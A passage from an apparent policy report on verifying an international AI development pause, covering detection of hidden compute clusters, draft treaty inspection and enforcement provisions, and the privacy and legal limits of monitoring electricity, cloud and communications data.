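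MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* extends the cluster rule in the institute's treaty to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise them. Consumer graphics cards are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and a registry of AI chips would not include them either.

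### Work done after pretraining

A hidden project could also skip pretraining and improve an existing model. Many developers publish their models' weights, and according to Barnett, the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index, while o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI concentrated on this later stage of training with a smaller model, so GPT-5 took less total compute than the older GPT-4.5.

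Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, can take very little compute. Magic's larger model scored above 90 percent on the 2026 edition of a difficult American school mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used only about 0.2 percent as much compute as its pretraining. The reinforcement learning took about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in six days. Leading developers probably use far more, and skill at competition problems doesn't make a model dangerous. But a treaty that limited only pretraining would not cover this work. Kaplan (2026) raises the same objection to limits based on pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

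The draft treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that in about six months, so inspectors could not rely on the cluster rule alone to enforce the training limit.

A hidden project can be even smaller if someone has already trained a dangerous model, because running it may take only a few chips, as Barnett notes. Inspectors would then have to look for any cluster large enough to run a copy, and no state could prove that it had deleted all its copies.

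### Would a small project fall behind?

The main counterargument is that the leading projects keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 30 times the cost of 10,000 H100s. If a hidden cluster stays the same size while a rival's compute grows fourfold a year, then after three years the cluster's size relative to the rival's is 1/64 of what it was. A government that mainly fears losing a military race could reasonably worry less about such a project.

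For a government that fears what a particular model could do, how long a hidden project would take to match that model matters more than how the project ranks against others. 10,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that went into Grok 4. If the compute needed for the same capability fell tenfold in a year, the same chips could then match Grok 4 in about five months. If it fell threefold a year, the project would have to wait two years before it could do so that quickly. The hidden project would start a year or two late but would still reach the same capability.

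A treaty that stopped the leading projects would let a hidden one catch up and eventually overtake them. It would also remove some of the help that followers get from leaders, such as distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. MIRI's estimates of 16- to 60-fold measure how quickly followers catch up with capabilities that others have already reached. Progress beyond the last legal model would probably be slower, unless AI systems could do much of the research themselves.

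Barnett rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse and advances in algorithms as almost impossible. Researchers would still know a published method after inspectors dismantled a hidden cluster.

### How many places inspectors would have to watch

As the size that matters falls, the number of possible sites grows. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim:

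| Smallest site of interest | H100-equivalents | Data centers worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Pilz and Heim made no estimate for 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten inferred a range for it from the other two. All the counts are probably too low by now, and the 10 MW count already left out some company-owned and Chinese sites in 2023.

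An inspectorate making 500 visits a year could inspect every data center above 10 MW in eight months to three years, if the 2023 counts still held. Inspecting every one above 0.1 MW would take 20 to 60 years. These visits would cover only known data centers. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could be in any building with a suitable power supply, and the United States alone has millions of businesses that use about as much electricity as such a cluster.

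The number of possible violators grows as well. Few organisations can spend $310 million on chips in secret, but a university department or a moderately rich person could afford the $3.1 million for 100 H100s.

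## What governments and companies would have to accept

The smaller the projects a treaty bans, the more buildings inspectors have to enter, and the more states and companies must give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is the fullest account of what they would have to accept. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body under it would keep the records and coordinate inspections.

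### Gathering the chips

Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared site. The state would also have to give the technical body a register of these chips and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

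Companies would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and be monitored, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer subsidised electricity or buy the chips. The US government could also force a sale through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays the owner.

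The 120-day deadline looks too short for the smallest clusters. According to an appendix to the treaty, states are expected to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. A state acting in good faith could therefore miss the deadline by eight months or more, and its rivals would have trouble telling whether it was late or hiding chips.

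Under the treaty, inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous consent, because the buyer could leave the treaty and keep making chips for years. States outside the treaty could normally buy neither, which would give them a reason to join.

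Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, whose legal status China disputes. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a useful precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Chip inspectors could work there on similar terms without anyone settling the dispute over Taiwan's status.

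### Military and intelligence sites

Armies and intelligence agencies may own clusters well above the limit, and they will not want foreign inspectors inside. If a treaty exempted their sites completely, a state could keep 50,000 unmonitored chips on an army base without having to hide them. The draft treaty instead allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair.

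Arms control offers one compromise. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants for up to thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the plant. This was enough because a missile is large and has to leave the factory before it can be used.

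An AI chip can stay on an army base while the files it produces leave over a cable, so inspectors at the gate would do better to watch what goes in. They could agree on a number of chips for the base and let new ones in only in exchange for old ones. That would cap the military's computing power without revealing how it is used, but the cap would have to be low. Even 2,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in about six days, if they ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume.

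In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest researching data centers built in containers. Inspectors would check and monitor the equipment, but the army could move it to a secret location to protect it from enemy missiles. A treaty that used this method would have to exempt the containers from its register of locations, and inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could open one unnoticed. A simpler recommendation, which states could start following now at little cost, is to build AI facilities away from secret weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that a later visit would expose less.

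### Trusting the equipment

Monitoring devices also cause suspicion. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

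Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, while the Chip Security Act was still a bill. They may have done so mainly to help Chinese chipmakers, but the episode shows how a tracking proposal can hurt sales before it becomes law.

China might be more open to a location check that it had helped design and that applied equally to American chips. But according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A Chinese inspector therefore can't be sure that a tracking function in an Nvidia chip does nothing else, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip.

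Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in devices separate from the AI chips, such as monitors on network cables. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in an older factory or test them without destroying them. The team estimates that developers might design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas a new function inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. But the devices would monitor only data centers that a state had declared.

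### Trusting a rival to police its own companies

International inspectors could not search a whole country for small clusters, so national authorities would do most of this work. The draft treaty requires each state to create or empower an agency that tells researchers what the treaty forbids, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report banned discoveries they make by accident. National authorities would also collect mandatory reports from chip owners and full sales records from manufacturers and distributors. International inspectors might see only a sample of those records.

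This leaves international inspectors at a disadvantage. For clusters of 100 chips, Scher and colleagues rate interviews and undercover operations as very useful to domestic authorities. For international inspectors, they consider interviews less reliable and give undercover operations no role, because a state would be unlikely to tolerate foreign agents posing as chip dealers. Whistleblowers are more useful to international inspectors than to domestic authorities, because the inspectors have fewer other sources.

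The draft treaty tries to make up for this by letting inspectors accompany domestic officials when they move chips. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. That would reassure the two main rivals, but a French or Japanese company might be reluctant to share its secrets with a body that had to pass them on to both.

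An honest government may also fail to get information out of its own companies. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration obtained emergency approval for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February. They argued that no emergency justified skipping the usual public consultation, and that the survey would force miners to reveal confidential information. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the day after they sued. On 1 March the agency settled, dropped the emergency survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

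The dispute over the survey was mostly about procedure, and the settlement left the agency free to propose a new survey with public consultation. The dispute still matters for a treaty because cryptocurrency mines are the buildings inspectors would most easily mistake for AI data centers. A foreign inspectorate that relied on the survey would have lost the data within weeks, and it might have wondered whether the government had really wanted to win. A treaty's members would therefore need to pass domestic laws that give their agencies clear powers, as the United States did for the Chemical Weapons Convention with an implementing act in 1998.

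### Trade secrets

Inspectors can check whether chips are missing without reading anyone's code. A register of chips shows how much computing power a company has, which competitors would like to know, but it doesn't show how the company trains its models.

Checking what the chips do is far more intrusive. For medium-sized training runs, the draft treaty would require developers to report all their training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data center, would then have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, and the site would log what they looked at, but an expert could still remember a good idea.

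Companies in other industries already accept continuous inspection. The US government permanently stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless an inspector is on site. But these inspectors work for the companies' own government, and a new AI training method is worth much more to a competitor than what an inspector sees in a slaughterhouse.

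Harack and colleagues propose a way to check code and data without showing them to an inspector. It has four steps:

1. While a data center works, its equipment produces a short string of characters from the code and data in use. This string, called a cryptographic commitment, doesn't reveal the originals, but it would no longer match if someone changed them.
2. The company later sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that the rival states have built and secured together.
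3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the commitments.
4. The computers test whether the work followed the treaty's rules, and only the result comes out.

Leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments. Network monitors could produce them instead, and a treaty could use both so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system. But someone would have to inspect all the equipment and keep watching it, or an owner could route forbidden work around the monitors. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data center computing but could after five years of serious effort.

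| | Scher and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Moved into declared sites if they are in small clusters | Monitored by devices installed in data centers |
| Code and data | Read by American and Chinese inspectors | Tested by computers in a neutral data center |
| Military sites | More automated monitoring, fewer visits | Perhaps inspected containers at secret locations |
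| Undeclared sites | Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Mainly satellites and intelligence |
| Readiness | Could start with human inspectors | Needs years of development |

The second design would protect trade secrets better, but it wouldn't make hidden projects any easier to find, because a company that never declared its data center would produce no commitments to check. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many small sites will become practical, so their monitors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

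### What happens after a violation

Detection does little to deter a state that expects no punishment. Under the draft treaty, a state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If doubts remained, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

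Twenty visits is generous compared with the three or seven a year that the Soviet Union and the United States discussed in 1963. In the earlier example of a satellite search, eight of 58 suspect buildings were hidden data centers. Visiting 20 of those buildings at random would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one hidden data center. If there were only one, the chance would be 34 percent.

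The council's voting rule is a much bigger weakness. The council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot do. Either could also block a finding that it had violated the treaty. The formal procedure would therefore work reliably only against other countries, though a veto would look suspicious and the draft treaty lets the United States and China run their own investigations.

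If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft treaty would allow members to sabotage a dangerous project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data center. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

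Nuclear history gives mixed evidence about such measures. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite United Nations sanctions. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Force was at least an option there because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war. Each would probably threaten to impose trade sanctions or to resume its own AI development. The second threat is believable, but carrying it out would end the AI treaty.

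The response might also come too late. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a state with 100,000 H100s in declared data centers could expel the inspectors and exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about three hours, well before it had to acknowledge a complaint. The treaty would require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its AI clusters, but a state that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply.

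Scher and colleagues mention two stronger safeguards that they left out of their draft agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or they could keep important hardware in third countries. Either would allow a quick response without bombing. But the switches would require China to accept remote shutdown, which its regulator had raised as a danger in Nvidia's chips, and the United States to give China the same power over American data centers.

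### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

Support for some form of international oversight grew during 2026. In June, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026).

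The companies have a commercial reason to want verification. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a laboratory would put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone. A slowdown would be less risky if, as Fortune (2026) puts it, someone could verify that it was happening and hold every company to the same rules. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that it hoped to contribute to US-led work on verification tools. The open letter's central request names no particular tool, so a signatory could support it without supporting a chip registry or inspections.

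In November, Anthropic's chief executive went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of development. Judging by their headings, all five concern overseeing developers, and an evaluator can't be embedded in a company that nobody knows about. For China, Amodei wants coordination on safety and continued export controls. The controls would limit how many chips a Chinese project could hide but would not reveal the project. He opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

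The White House took a lighter approach. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message as "police yourselves". Auditors might notice if one of these companies left some of its chips out of its records, but they would have no reason to look for anyone else's chips.

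Britain has proposed an international agreement that Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure works only for projects whose owners are willing to report them, but independent checks could in principle include a search for undeclared chips.

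During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both governments, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or before November. This is far from negotiating inspections, although officials could use an incident channel to ask about a suspicious data center.

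Scher and colleagues recommend that the two countries begin with steps such as setting up hotlines and exchanging confidential yearly lists of where their data centers are and how much capacity they have. Each country could then compare the other's list with its own satellite images and purchase records, years before either had to let an inspector in.

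## What monitoring reveals about people, and how to reveal less

A list of data centers exposes companies and governments but hardly any private individuals. Other records investigators might want are more personal. Household electricity readings can show when a family is asleep, and an engineer's messages might mention an illness or a job application. The table ranks the main types of data roughly by intrusiveness.

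| Data | Who is exposed | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | Chipmakers and their customers | Production problems, future products, military orders |
| Chip location | Chip owners | Where a company is expanding |
| Electricity records | Businesses and households | Working hours, sleep, absences, appliances |
| Cloud customers' identities | Anyone who rents computing power | Who is training a large model and who pays for it |
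| Contents of workloads | AI developers and the people in their data | Trade secrets, medical and financial details |
| Staff communications | Employees, their families and friends, journalists | Beliefs, health, relationships, confidential sources |

### Factory and chip records

Wafer and yield counts describe machines, so they reveal almost nothing about individuals, but they are very sensitive for companies. A competitor who learned that a chipmaker's yield had fallen from 85 to 50 percent would know that the chipmaker's cost per working die had risen by 70 percent. Factory logs may name the worker who ran each machine, but inspectors can count wafers without those names.

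A registry of large clusters would mostly list companies. A server normally stays in one building, so checking its location reveals nothing about anyone's movements. Checking consumer graphics cards would reveal more, because many are in people's homes. If a card had to answer a location check every hour, the replies would show when its owner's computer was on. Replies from a laptop could show that its owner had gone abroad.

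American law already limits the tracking of phones. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to phone companies' records of where customers' phones had been. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that one reason was that people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone, so they don't really choose to share their location. Nobody needs an AI chip in the same way, and a company would probably have a weaker claim to privacy for its servers.

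### Heat and electricity

Investigators can look for data centers by the power they use and the heat they give off. American police have used the same clues to find people growing cannabis under bright lamps, so courts have already considered how far such searches may go.

At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, a federal agent and another man pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house, and the house was warmer than its neighbours. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, utility bills and informants' tips, and agents found more than 100 cannabis plants inside.

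In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search and presumptively required a warrant. The rule applies when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn something about a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in. The government had argued that the imager measured only heat leaving the outside walls and revealed nothing intimate. The majority replied that every detail of a home is intimate.

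Industrial buildings have less protection than homes. In 1986 the court allowed officials to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air, and the *Kyllo* majority kept that distinction. So an American agency could probably photograph the cooling fans on a warehouse without a warrant. It might also be able to measure the building's heat, but neither case settled that.

A thermal survey of a whole city would be riskier because it would include homes. In an image with 3.5-metre pixels, a house 10 metres wide would span about three pixels, which might be enough to show an unusually hot roof. Software could blank out residential streets before anyone saw the picture, but the survey would then miss a cluster in a garage. The legal protection may also weaken as more companies sell thermal satellite images, because a government could argue that the technology is now in general public use.

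Electricity meters can reveal much more about a home than its heat does. Naperville, Illinois, replaced its residents' meters with smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes. The city keeps the readings for up to three years, or about 105,000 readings per home. Refrigerators, televisions and grow lamps each draw power in a recognisable pattern, so an analyst can work out which appliances a home has and when people use them. A residents' group sued, saying the readings would show when people ate, slept, went out and charged their cars.

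In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed that collecting these readings was a search. The city had argued that residents shared the data voluntarily when they bought electricity. The judges rejected this because residents had no other supplier and could not opt out of the smart meters.

The city still won, because the judges considered the search reasonable. Smart meters help a utility restore power after an outage and charge less when demand is low. The utility's own staff read the data, and the city had promised not to share the data with police without a warrant or court order. The Seventh Circuit warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave officials outside the utility easier access.

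That warning matters for anyone who wants to search meter data for hidden AI chips. Such a search would be meant to find lawbreakers, so the government would lose one of the main reasons the judges approved Naperville's programme. The ruling also concerns a city-owned utility. Many Americans buy electricity from private companies, which the Fourth Amendment restricts only when they act for the government.

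### The Sacramento cannabis searches

Sacramento's public utility gave police easy access to customer data. For more than a decade, police asked the utility several times a year to search its database of 650,000 customers for heavy users of electricity, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented people who sued the utility. The utility also studied hourly readings for patterns that might indicate cannabis growing. It gave police more than 33,000 tips.

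Some of those tips led police to innocent people. On EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* page, Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. The first time, he says, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside and searched his home without a warrant. The second time, deputies told him that the utility had reported his high electricity use. He says they called him a liar and threatened to arrest him. Nguyen says nobody has ever grown cannabis at his home. EFF also alleges that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of the utility's lists before passing it on.

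The utility argued in its defence that it owned the data, that customers had consented and that it had a free speech right to search its own records. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the judge accepted none of these arguments and at the hearing called the programme "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code".

The plaintiffs won part of their case. In January 2026 the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that the utility had violated a California law on the confidentiality of electricity data. It ordered the utility to stop giving police customer data by zip code unless they had an ongoing investigation. The plaintiffs lost their claim under the California Constitution and all their claims against the city and its police chief. In March two of the plaintiffs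 asked the court to make the utility pay about $2.1 million in legal fees.

A search for hidden chips could easily work the same way. If officials regularly asked a utility to name every customer with a large, steady load, they would be looking for suspects without evidence of a particular violation. The Sacramento judge held that such routine requests are not an investigation. Asking about one warehouse after a batch of chips had gone missing nearby would be much easier to defend.

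The ruling provides limited protection outside Sacramento. It comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it, and it depends on a state law that legislators could change. A government that wanted to search every customer's records for AI clusters would probably have to pass a law that clearly allowed it, and courts would then have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

### Who rents the chips

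A project that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud company. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies already have billing details and basic data on how customers use their hardware. They argue that a cloud company could probably use these data, without reading the customer's code, to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one and to calculate how much compute the job takes.

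But the customer named on a bill may be a shell company. On 29 January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. The companies' foreign resellers would have had to do the same, according to BIS.

The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and source of payment. Someone with these reports could learn who was building a model, who was funding it and perhaps where the staff worked.

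The identity checks would have reached far beyond AI developers. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, called the definition of cloud services "expansive". It included services most of whose customers have never trained an AI model, such as proxies, which people may use to hide their internet address, and services that help ordinary websites load quickly.

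The proposal never became a final rule. Public comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after that. President Trump has since revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the source of the duty to report training runs. The identity checks came from an earlier order that he signed at the end of his first term.

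The November 2026 export rule on remote use achieves part of the same purpose. It covers data centers that serve Chinese companies, including those based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in China, according to Morrison Foerster. A data center operator therefore has to find out who owns its large customers. The rule exposes far fewer people than the 2024 proposal, but it wouldn't identify an American company training a forbidden model.

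Heim and colleagues would extend identity checks to domestic customers, but only to those using enough compute to train the most advanced models. Few customers use that much, because it costs at least tens of millions of dollars. A company that wanted to avoid the check could divide its work among several accounts or cloud providers. The providers would then have to check many smaller customers to learn which accounts had the same owner and add up their use.

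The Fourth Amendment applies to the American government and doesn't stop a private company from collecting data for its own purposes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies too, which need a legal basis for using personal data and should not collect more than their purpose requires. A European cloud company could still check identities if a law required it, but it would have trouble justifying a permanent file on every customer's internet addresses. The regulation protects people, not businesses, so it wouldn't cover most records of a company's chips.

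### What the chips are computing

Usage records can show that a customer ran 10,000 chips for a month, but not whether the customer's model was dangerous. To learn that, officials would have to look at the code, the training data or the model. This would expose the developer's secrets and any personal details in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' scans, an inspector checking the data might see medical records.

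Lu distinguishes between these two levels of access. Under American law, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company in the ordinary course of business. In 1979, for example, the Supreme Court decided that police did not need a warrant to obtain a list of the numbers someone had dialled. Lu argues by analogy that the government could probably require cloud companies to report how much compute a customer bought, when they used it and how they paid.

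The contents of a customer's files are different, especially if the customer has encrypted them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys, so the cloud company cannot read the data. A customer who does this clearly expects privacy, but whether courts would treat that expectation as reasonable is an open question. Lu thinks they might, and compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never prevented police from translating a letter they obtained lawfully.

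Whether the Fourth Amendment applies also depends on who does the searching. If a cloud company searches its customers' files for its own business reasons, it doesn't apply. Courts have accepted this reasoning when Google and Facebook searched for images of child abuse. The companies had to report any images they found, but no law required them to search. If a law made cloud companies inspect AI training data that they had never looked at before, a court might treat them as agents of the government, and the usual limits on searches would apply.

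A warrant would remove most of this difficulty for a single suspect. A judge could authorise a search of one customer's files if there were good evidence of a crime. But if only the customer had the key, any data the cloud company handed over would be unreadable. A government might then want to make the company build a way around the encryption.

Lu argues that this would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech and limits the government's power to make anyone speak. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the task isn't too burdensome. Reporting the size of a training run would meet that test. Judging whether a model could help with cyberattacks, as the 2024 proposal would have required, might not meet it, because the answer is partly a matter of opinion.

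Forcing a company to write a decryption tool goes further. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and Lu says a company that promises privacy would be forced to contradict itself in code. A similar argument arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to get past an iPhone's security. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court fully resolved the question.

The Fourth Amendment argument looks stronger, because a federal appeals court has protected the contents of emails held by an internet provider even though the provider's terms let it access them. The free speech argument is less certain. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool could well count as functional. Usage reports are legally safer, but they reveal less about danger. Lu acknowledges that officials have to weigh how easy something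 is to measure against how well it indicates risk.

### Staff communications

Reading employees' messages would intrude most on private life, because an engineer at an AI company also writes to a spouse, a doctor and perhaps a journalist or a trade union. Even a record of who contacted whom, without the messages, can be revealing, since repeated calls to a cancer clinic suggest an illness. If a project has 1,000 staff and each has 200 contacts, monitoring all the staff could expose up to 200,000 other people.

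Under the Fourth Amendment, American courts protect the contents of emails much more than the addresses on them, but the amendment generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad. An American intelligence agency could therefore intercept a Chinese engineer's messages without the warrant it would need for an American's. American law also wouldn't prevent China from intercepting Americans' messages.

Heavy monitoring could also make a secret project harder to expose, because an employee who believes somebody reads every message is less likely to contact an inspector. Baker and colleagues proposed private interviews with questions agreed in advance, which would reveal far less about employees' lives. But the interviews would miss anything staff had agreed to conceal, while an intercepted message might reveal it.

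### Size limits and coarser data

The simplest way to protect private people is to ignore small users of power and computing. An average American home draws a little over 1 kilowatt, so a 1 MW customer uses about as much electricity as 800 homes. If investigators asked utilities only about customers above 1 MW, they would have no reason to look at anyone's house. Limits like this are easy to apply, and Executive Order 14110 used one in its reporting rule for computing clusters.

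That limit would miss smaller projects. A cluster of 100 H100s would draw only about a tenth of it, yet could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level banned by the draft treaty, in ten months. To find every cluster of 16 H100s, inspectors would have to look for loads of about 20 kilowatts. Twenty strong grow lamps draw about the same amount, so the inspectors would flag many of the people Sacramento's police were looking for.

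Location checks can also be limited to a rough location, as signal-delay checks already are. Much of the technology exists, though no law yet requires it. A rough location is enough to enforce an export ban, but an inspectorate couldn't use it to tell whether 10,000 chips had moved from a declared data center to a hidden one in the next town.

### Aggregate figures

A utility could give inspectors totals for a district instead of readings for each customer. Statistical agencies already publish figures this way, and they withhold a total if it covers so few businesses that readers could work out one company's share. But inspectors could easily miss a hidden site in a total. If a town normally draws 100 MW and its use varies by 3 MW with the weather, they wouldn't notice a 1 MW cluster.

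Another option is to summarise each large customer's readings in two numbers, average use and load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

If the shopping center in the earlier example draws 10 MW for half the day and 2 MW for the other half, its load factor is 0.6. The data center's load is constant, so its load factor is 1. The utility could report only customers that average more than 1 MW with a load factor above 0.8. Inspectors would receive two numbers for each of these customers instead of almost 3,000 quarter-hourly readings a month.

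Utilities could do this with the data they already have, but a project could avoid detection by varying its power use or splitting into sites below 1 MW. Some people would still object to the search itself, even if the utility shared only the summary. EFF complained that Sacramento's utility searched detailed readings on behalf of police and passed on what it learned. A utility that calculated load factors for inspectors would be doing something similar, though with a 1 MW limit it would be searching the records of large businesses rather than homes.

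### Sealed records

Companies could keep detailed records and open them only when there was evidence against a particular customer. Naperville's rule that police need a warrant or court order works this way. Heim and colleagues note that some governments also require communications companies to keep data on their customers for a set time.

Investigators can use sealed records to confirm a suspicion, but if nobody suspects a hidden cluster, its electricity readings will go unread. The records may also be gone by the time somebody needs them. Naperville keeps readings for at most three years, so an investigator could not use them to check a site that had shut down four years earlier. Keeping records longer would help, but it would also give thieves and future officials more data to misuse.

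Someone should record who opens the files and why. In the Sacramento case, the utility had not kept many of its communications with the police, so the plaintiffs' lawyers had to obtain documents from other local governments and go through nearly 100,000 pages to reconstruct what had happened. A log that neither the utility nor the police could alter would have made this much easier.

### Analysis inside secure hardware

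The neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose is one way to test a company's files without showing them to inspectors. Another is to use the company's own computers. With confidential computing, a processor has a protected area that even the owner of the computer cannot look into. A check could work as follows:

1. Inspectors and the company agree on a program that tests the records, and both examine its code.
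2. The processor loads the program into its protected area and signs a statement that identifies it.
3. The company checks the statement, then sends in its encrypted records and the key.
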